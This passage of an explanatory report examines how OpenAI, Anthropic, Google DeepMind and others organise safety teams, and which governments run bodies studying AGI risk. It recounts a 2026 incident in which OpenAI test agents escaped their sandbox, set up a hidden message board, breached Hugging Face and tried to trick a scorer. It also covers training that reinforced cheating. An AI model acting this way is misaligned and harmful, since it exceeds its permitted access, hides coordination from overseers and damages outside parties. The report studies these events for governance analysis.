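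Constantin and OpenAI disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. Constantin concluded from the Financial Times report that no single team any longer had the whole picture. OpenAI in effect answered that Jain has it. But Jain runs all of Safety Systems, and OpenAI's statement named nobody under him whose main job is to combine the findings on biology, hacking and self-improvement. That job matters because the risks interact. An agent that can both hack servers and improve its own training is more dangerous than separate assessments of the two abilities might indicate. If somebody at OpenAI does this work full time, the company's answer is right in practice as well as formally.

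### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident mainly concerned security and the agents' behaviour, but it also showed that OpenAI communicated warnings poorly internally.

The agents were supposed to work alone, but they had been using an internal store of software packages as a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before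 Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In early July the agents' activity knocked out the package store. The security team opened an incident and rebuilt the store, which wiped the message board, apparently by accident. The leaders of that response did not know the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Testing resumed, the agents rebuilt the board by 8 July, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face.

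OpenAI took more than a week to find out that its own agents were connected to an attack on Hugging Face. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI staff made the connection to their own agents three days later. The company has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

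The merger of safety and research can't explain the missed warnings in May and June, because Chen's memo became public only on 10 July. The old structure didn't prevent them either, since Preparedness was by all accounts still a central team when people elsewhere in the company saw the message board and failed to tell the right colleagues. OpenAI's summary does not make clear whether anyone told Preparedness. It describes those who saw the activity in May only as "an internal team".

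OpenAI asked two outside groups to investigate the agents: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be misaligned. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of their report. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

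The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well it investigated the incident or whether its planned remedies were adequate. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June. Their findings about the agents are therefore independent evidence, but the account of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI.

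### Who can hold back a model

OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since the Superalignment team closed. At first Altman sat on the committee and it could only make recommendations. In September 2024 he left and the committee gained the power to oversee safety evaluations and delay major releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

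The committee gained some outside backing a year later, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to adopt a new business structure. Kolter sits on the board of the non-profit foundation that formally controls the business, and can observe all meetings of the business's board. OpenAI also promised to put decisions about safety before financial considerations.

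The committee's practical power is hard to judge. Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases" until the company had put certain protections in place, which sounds slightly weaker than a power to impose delays. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode was cautiously optimistic about the committee, especially if it could hire its own staff. Without such staff, its members would have to depend largely on tests and explanations from the people they oversee.

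The committee's published powers also leave a gap, because they concern releases. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the committee might have had no reason to consider it. The same would be true of any agent that does damage while it is still working inside the company.

The evidence that someone at OpenAI can block a model is better for models that customers will use. On 28 September 2026 the company announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised limits and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the decision followed concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. A week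 before the announcement, the company had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards.

This counts against the simplest criticism of the merger, that safety staff under a research executive could never stop a product. But it is only one case, and the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and the heads of the leading AI companies were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also still had something new to sell, because a related model, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out on 29 September. It is not public whether Jain, Glaese, Altman or the committee made the decision.

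### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. By his account, the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and he received no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

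OpenAI's research leaders gave a quite different account in a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). They said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of policies on sensitive information, and described a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had made public. They denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said OpenAI was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. They agreed with the three that developers must preserve the ability to monitor their models.

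Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, and an employer may have good legal reasons for keeping that private. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to share information with outside investigators can easily break a rule about sharing it, especially if the limits are vague. Wang thought remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outsiders could get them fired. If they do, OpenAI's motive will make little difference to the next investigation.

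The three addressed their letter of 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee. They had few other places to send it, since the head of safety had taken part in at least one of the dismissals and reported to the research leadership. The public reply came from the research leaders.

David Robinson, who had left in late September, criticised the company on other grounds. In three and a half years at OpenAI he had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too risky to release. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October he argued that periodic failures are inevitable because OpenAI releases systems, finds faults and then adds safeguards, and that the failures grow as the models improve. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning,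 according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving security and real-time monitoring. The decisions of the previous fortnight gave his reply some support. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a post Robinson wrote before he left, in which he conceded that OpenAI was changing significantly by the day but doubted that it was changing fast enough. His essay also challenges the idea that reorganising teams can fix safety. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that he thought the trouble lay deeper than specific rules or laws, in the culture of the companies.

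### Merged or separate

The case for merging safety with research is strongest where the danger develops during training. OpenAI's researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. They found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and that training had then reinforced the habit. Safety researchers working on that run would have had a chance to change the rewards before the habit set in. Safety staff who are merged into research also share the chips and schedule of the people building the model, whereas Superalignment had to ask for chips and was reportedly refused.

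Keeping safety teams separate also has advantages. Chen justified the merger by pointing to more frequent training and shorter release cycles. Safety staff may sometimes need to resist those same pressures, which is harder when their promotions and computing budgets depend on the executive in charge of the schedule. A separate team can also collect warnings from all the others. At OpenAI, one group noticed the message board in May, on-call staff handled an alert about it in June, and the leaders of the July response didn't know about it. Someone who had seen all the evidence might have stopped the tests.

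OpenAI's history doesn't show that a separate team would have done so. Superalignment was separate and lost its dispute over computing power. Preparedness was still in place during the warnings of May and June, and the merged organisation later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. A separate team seems to have little power unless it also has a secure budget, access to the company's internal monitoring and the right to stop work.

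The two arguments are about different jobs. Researchers who shape a model's behaviour need to be close to its training, and most of them probably belong with the people who run it. Those who judge whether the result is safe enough have more reason to be separate, since they may have to reject their colleagues' work. OpenAI could keep alignment researchers under Glaese and have a small assessment team report directly to the Safety and Security Committee. This would slow work somewhat, and the assessors would still need the model's builders to help them understand it. The committee would also have to take responsibility for internal models. No release was pending in June, and an assessor who saw the warnings then would have needed the authority to stop an evaluation.

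## Where safety teams sit at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Far less is public about other developers' safety teams than about OpenAI's. Outsiders depend mainly on the companies' own documents, especially their safety frameworks. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's policy on which dangers it will test for, which results should trigger stronger safeguards, and who decides what happens next.

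### What safety frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the study for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%.

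Governance makes up a quarter of the score, and the median for it was 20%. Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 scored 75% because their frameworks are clear about who decides and on what basis.

The twelve companies did much worse at giving anyone independent the power to contest a decision. Eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, seven scored zero for internal audit, and nine scored 10% or less for oversight by a board committee. None had an established central office coordinating all its work on AI risk. OpenAI had the best-scoring advisory committee, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Most of the companies therefore have a procedure for approving a model but nobody independent who can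 contest the approval.

Developers promise even less about staffing in their frameworks. SaferAI's governance criteria cover decisions, advice, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency, but not the size or budget of a safety team. Anthropic came closest to a staffing commitment by making one executive responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" to its policy. The chip company NVIDIA refers to risk management teams with the authority to intervene, but doesn't explain their exact roles. A developer could probably halve its safety staff and still formally meet most of these commitments.

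Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value, so a careful company with a brief framework could score below a careless one with a detailed framework. They give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. It had committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually report them. Its draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published that August, left those thresholds out.

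California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear, which gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague.

Outside auditors could check whether practice matches the documents. Anthropic's framework provided for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked. In December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How much those auditors reveal about safety teams will depend on whether they can interview staff and see internal decisions.

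### Anthropic's teams and its scaling officer

Anthropic has several safety teams. One works on interpretability, and another, alignment science, studies whether models deceive people or resist oversight. These two are the most relevant to loss of control. The frontier red team tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the safeguards team tries to detect and block misuse. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to do similar work.

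Anthropic also describes safety as part of all its key teams, so its safety work is partly in separate teams and partly spread across others. It has not published how many safety staff it has. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) puts the total workforce at about 2,300 at the end of 2025, while Olson's figure for February 2026 is 2,000. Glass.ai's 119 safety workers would be about 5% of staff on Observer's figure and 6% on Olson's.

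Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has the clearest individual authority over models. Stelling and colleagues evaluated the May 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, the officer and the chief executive received reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer, and complaints about the officer could go to the board.

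Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer position, three times the next-highest score. However, they could not tell whether the officer was meant to make management decisions or check them. The difference matters because Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He is senior enough to stop a model, but he also helps lead the research he would be stopping. OpenAI created much the same problem when it merged safety and research.

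Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new version as a plan that the company can change at any time. It no longer commits Anthropic to pausing on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Instead, the company is to publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a roadmap of planned safety work. Major advances in capability need approval from the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints most of the board. This is more people than the previous version required, although the new one contains less guidance on when they should refuse.

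A product group, Anthropic Labs, was closely involved in Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model. The company set up the group in January 2026 to develop experimental products, under former chief product officer Mike Krieger and Ben Mann, an engineer who had worked on alignment and preventing harm. According to Observer, one of the group's first major decisions was to withhold Claude Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Krieger and Mann then oversaw its limited release to more than 50 organisations. Safety teams may well have supplied the evidence for withholding the model. The episode suggests that product leaders can make a cautious decision, at least when the danger is as easy to demonstrate as hacking.

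### The trust, the founders and the prospectus

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus it filed on 26 October. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the trust should have five trustees.

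The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If management wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trustees could press or replace the directors they had chosen, but this might take too long if the release was days away. The scaling policy partly makes up for this. The 2025 version had Anthropic send the trust its deployment decisions and the supporting safety report before going ahead, and the 2026 version gives the trust a say in major advances.

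The seven co-founders have separate control through a company called Founder LLC, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the founders decides how to use that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so chief executive Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone.

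Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's original design already let a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees, and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

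An override by founders and employees is probably less worrying than one by outside investors, since insiders know the models better and many joined because of the company's mission. But each founder owns more than 240 million shares, whose value a long delay could reduce. The trust therefore protects better against investors demanding faster profits than against a mistake shared by founders and staff. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain power as founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

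The prospectus presents safety and commercial success as largely compatible. The Straits Times quotes it as describing a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". The company also warns investors that its decisions may conflict with its financial interests and that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

Mowshowitz thought that the filing understated both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he read it, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. The filing's tone is weak evidence, because any company selling shares has reasons to sound normal. The business plan is more informative for investors. Mowshowitz found that it centres on AI systems improving their successors, and that Anthropic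 expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Under that plan, some of the most dangerous use of its models would happen inside the company, before any release.

The written limits on such internal use are weak. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised for having no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing costly choices, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These choices cost Anthropic money, but they mostly concern customers and releases rather than internal deployment. The published powers of OpenAI's board committee have a similar gap.

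### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind distinguishes AGI safety research from safety work on its products. In August 2024 its AGI safety and alignment team described itself as the company's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. The team studied alignment and interpretability and tested models for dangerous abilities. It was part of a larger safety organisation led by Anca Dragan, which also included a team that trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely.

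In 2025, Google DeepMind had separate internal councils for AGI risk and for broader reviews. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analysed risks from AGI, and its stated role was to recommend safety measures rather than impose them. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles, so its work extended to products.

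It is much less clear who at Google DeepMind can halt a model's deployment. The Future of Life Institute, which grades the safety practices of nine developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), could not identify an internal body able to do so independently of the company's executives. It urged the company to establish clear decision-making authority.

Stelling and colleagues had found the same weakness. They gave Google DeepMind's framework 12% for governance, the third-lowest of the twelve frameworks, noting that it mentioned "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without explaining what they were. Yet it was the only one to cover all four risk areas they had suggested: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind has since updated the framework, and told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented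 the new version. The company appears to have thought harder about which dangers to look for than about who should act on the results, though it may have internal rules it hasn't published.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Under Meta's framework, a leadership team makes decisions about models, with advice from outside experts "where relevant". Meta commits to stop development if safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes the framework describes. If a competitor's model could already do the same damage, Meta might not have to stop. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 15% for governance. Meta later published a revised version, which the Future of Life Institute credits with provisions on loss of control and more detail on how Meta identifies risks.

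Safety staff at Meta may find it hard to object openly for fear of punishment. The Future of Life Institute considered the company's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the developer for which the institute's finding is harshest. It found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about deployment. xAI had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition but did not answer this one, so it may have safety staff who were not visible from outside. xAI's framework does describe responses to incidents, but each step is discretionary. For example, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risk is serious enough.

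Microsoft delegates responsibility for risk to designated senior executives, and was the only company to reach 75% on this criterion. It also has a chief responsible AI officer, but its framework is vague about the officer's duties. The framework is subject to independent internal audit, though Stelling and colleagues were unsure whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check that staff had followed the procedures.

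At Amazon, the team that tests for critical capabilities reports any worrying result to the senior vice-president in charge of the team developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. The vice-president is responsible for the model's success, but the other recipients are outside its development. A warning therefore has more ways out of the research organisation than at OpenAI, where a specialist's objection first passes through three research leaders. Amazon's framework also has the most detailed security measures of the twelve. These can prevent the theft of a model, but they don't show how many people at Amazon study whether a model might escape human control.

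### Mistral and the Chinese developers

France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but neither had done so when Stelling and colleagues did their evaluation. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made that promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It recommended that Mistral publish a full framework and its governance structure, and criticised Mistral's leaders for consistently downplaying the most severe risks.

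A company without a published framework may still have safety staff, as Z.ai's answers to the Future of Life Institute suggest. The company said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI controllable, which it had not published because the field was changing so quickly. It also reported that it had run a live emergency drill within the past year, kept a round-the-clock duty roster, and, as a safety test, trained a model to be good at potentially dangerous tasks involving deception or autonomy. The institute could not verify these answers. If they are accurate, somebody at Z.ai is working on AGI-specific risk, but outsiders cannot tell how many people do this work or to whom they report.

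Alibaba divides safety work between a team for its Qwen models and the company's security team. The Future of Life Institute found Alibaba more open than its peers about signs of misalignment in its models. DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, and the institute recorded no progress by the company. The institute attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to the rules they work under, rather than to their own safety leadership. State requirements may therefore lead to safety work that a Western company would present as its own policy.

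Neither assessment covers Moonshot, one of the strongest developers outside the United States, whose Kimi K3 had the third-highest score on Epoch AI's index in August 2026. Future of Life Institute staff chose which companies to assess partly from a leaderboard dated 11 April, three months before K3 came out.

Shanghai AI Laboratory is also missing from both. It is a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, so it resembles both a developer and a public body. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety consultancy. The framework covers loss of control as well as misuse, and uses "yellow lines" as early warnings before a model reaches unacceptable "red lines". The institute could not find a published policy of this kind at China's better-known companies.

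### How the AI Safety Index grades developers

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its index is the broadest regular comparison of developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts on AI and governance then graded the companies from A to F. Each expert graded only some categories and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each category, then averaged the six category grades.

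Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety, the category closest to AGI-specific risk, covers strategy, internal monitoring, technical research and support for outside researchers. In that category, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. These grades reflect the experts' view of what the risk requires, so a low grade does not necessarily mean that a company's team is small.

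The main objection to the Index is that it grades what companies disclose. It relies largely on public policies, research, news reports and the companies' own statements (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute accepts that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are true.

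The results give the objection some support. Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and they ranked first through fifth. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also let companies supply favourable evidence and was itself one of the 37 indicators.

If the information-sharing category is left out and the letter grades in the other five are converted to numbers and averaged, the companies stay in the same order, except that Alibaba overtakes Z.ai. This only partly removes the effect of disclosure, because most of the other categories also depend on what companies publish. The current harms category depends less on disclosure, since four of its nine indicators are benchmark tests of the models. Alibaba and Z.ai each received a C- in that category, well above Meta's D-. Disclosure may therefore explain part of Meta's lead over the Chinese companies, although these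 tests have little to do with loss of control.

Mistral objected that the framework did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, so it cannot monitor users as Anthropic or OpenAI can. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether customers can remove safeguards by retraining a model. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral finished below Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which also release open models, and it doesn't prevent a developer from publishing who approves its releases.

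Companies also score higher on one indicator if they endorse a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company could reject that policy and still have a large, well-placed safety team. The Index is most useful for finding out what developers have let outsiders see, and it cannot rank them by safety research capacity.

The table combines the Index with the governance scores from Stelling and colleagues, and includes OpenAI for comparison. "Unclear" means that neither assessment establishes whether the company has a team or procedure, so it may well have one. The table omits team size because comparable figures are not available.

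| Developer | Where safety staff sit | Who decides about models | Check on management | Framework governance score, 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dedicated teams, with some safety work in other teams | Scaling officer and chief executive; board and trust also approve major advances | Trust elects most of the board | 49% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Under the vice-president of research and safety | Company leaders, with an advisory group | Board safety committee | 35% | C |
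| Google DeepMind | Separate AGI and Gemini teams under one leader (2024) | Unclear | Unclear | 12% | C |
| Meta | Unclear | A leadership team | Unclear | 15% | D+ |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 16% | F |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Internal audit, scope unclear | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Unclear | Senior leaders, who receive reports of critical test results | Unclear | 21% | Not graded |
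| Mistral | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not scored | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not scored | D- |
| Alibaba | Qwen model team and company security team | Unclear | Unclear | Not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not scored | F |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not scored | Not graded |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not scored | Not graded |

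## Which countries have a public body for AGI-specific risk

About ten governments have set up an AI safety institute, or something like one, since 2023. These bodies have similar names but do very different work. One may test an unreleased model for signs that it would resist shutdown, while another may write guidance to help firms stop their chatbots from leaking customer data. The number of countries with a public body for AGI-specific risk therefore depends on what work a body must do to count as one.

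### A four-part test

A reasonable test has four parts:

1. A state or an international institution funds and directs the body.
2. Its mandate or programme covers loss of control or highly autonomous AI.
3. It has technical staff who do research or testing.
4. It is operating now.

METR is not a public body. Its evaluations of AI agents resemble the work of a government institute, but no government can tell it what to examine, and its agreement with OpenAI limited what it could study after the attack on Hugging Face. Companies may refuse a public body too, but a public body answers to ministers or a parliament, who can change its instructions or the law.

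LNE, France's national testing laboratory, would fail the second part on its own. LNE (2025) reports carrying out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics. Such evaluations can tell a buyer how accurately a system reads documents, but they give no evidence about whether an agent would evade human supervision.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI fails the third part because its experts assess other people's research. A body without its own researchers or testers has to rely on whatever developers and outside scientists choose to publish.

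The fourth part of the test excludes bodies that are only planned. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed the proposal (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The body might well pass the other parts, but it does not exist yet, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

The second part needs a further rule, because almost every institute now does something with AI agents. A standing programme on agents is enough to pass, but taking part in an occasional joint test is not, especially if the test is about fraud or data leaks. A body of any size can pass, even one with five researchers, so a pass doesn't mean that a country is doing enough.

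### The European AI Office: a regulator with a testing unit

The European Commission founded its AI Office in 2024 to implement the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is primarily a regulator, and regulators can work largely by reading documents companies submit, so it isn't clear that the office belongs in the same category as a research institute.

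Most of the European AI Office doesn't work on severe risks. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, only one of which is called AI Safety. The others include units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Safety unit had over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

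Other figures are slightly lower. The Commission's page gives more than 125 staff for the whole office, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 in July. Hiring, departures or rounding could explain these differences. The more important discrepancy is with the September 2025 field estimate, which listed 50 non-technical staff at the office and no technical staff. If Virkkunen's answer is right, either that estimate missed most of the EU's technical capacity or the office has built it since.

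The unit's work includes loss of control. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment call published in July, seeks technology specialists to build and run evaluations of general-purpose models, among other tasks. It lists loss of control as one of the specialisms the office wants, alongside cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Commission expected about 40 openings during 2027, subject to the budget, for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists. Initial contracts last one year, which makes it hard to attract people with permanent jobs at developers. The Commission had earlier recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

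The office also pays outsiders to do some of the research. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six lots, including one for loss of control. The contractors were to run workshops on how each harm might occur and develop evaluations for it. Another lot concerns the European Commission's plans for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, leads the consortium for the CBRN lot, which will test models and regularly brief the Commission on new developments (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Contracting gives a small unit access to specialists it could not hire quickly, but the people who understand the tests best don't work for the regulator and may leave when the contract ends.

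On this evidence the office passes all four parts. Its critics mostly question whether it is big enough. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks staffing is nowhere near what the risks require. The office also needs access to models, however well staffed it is. The same article reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders.

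### France and China: coalitions of existing bodies

France also has an institute, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), which the government launched on 31 January 2025. It brings together four existing organisations: LNE; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science institute; and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. Two government departments direct it, one responsible for national security and the other for business, according to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*. INESIA has no legal personality, so it depends on its members for staff.

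This arrangement let France start quickly with experienced people, but it makes the institute's resources hard to measure. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme in September on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI. That money isn't part of INESIA's budget, though INESIA may benefit from the results. The four members' combined budgets would be an even worse measure, because ANSSI works mostly on ordinary cybersecurity.

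Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* quotes Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, as wanting French evaluators to have a closer relationship with developers, who may refuse to share information such as a model's weights. He thinks public researchers must earn that access by building tests of their own that developers find worth discussing. This strategy is plausible for a country with one notable developer, Mistral, and no leverage over the American ones.

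INESIA passes in part. It is public and active and has technical people to draw on, but its stated purposes are national security and public trust in AI. Loss of control could fall under these purposes without anyone being assigned to study it. A named programme on loss of control would be enough for a full pass.

China's coalition is looser. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It links organisations such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The members have their own staff, budgets and research plans. Unlike INESIA, the association isn't clearly directed by a government department, so it is doubtful that it passes the first part of the test. Because it is a coordinating group,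 it doesn't obviously pass the third part either.

Some of the work it might coordinate is directly about AGI-specific risk. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a second version of their framework for frontier AI risks in July 2026. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has its own safety benchmark and, with a Cambridge researcher, led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The report's category of catastrophic risks mainly covers loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The report recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down.

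If each member is tested separately, Shanghai AI Laboratory arguably passes. It has state backing, a framework that covers loss of control, and plenty of technical staff. But it also trains models. Counting it would mean treating any state-owned developer's safety team as a public safety body, which would defeat the purpose of comparing developers with public bodies. China therefore passes only partially, because it has public researchers working on loss of control but no clearly public body whose task is to check other organizations' models for it.

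### Guidance, standards and research: five more institutes

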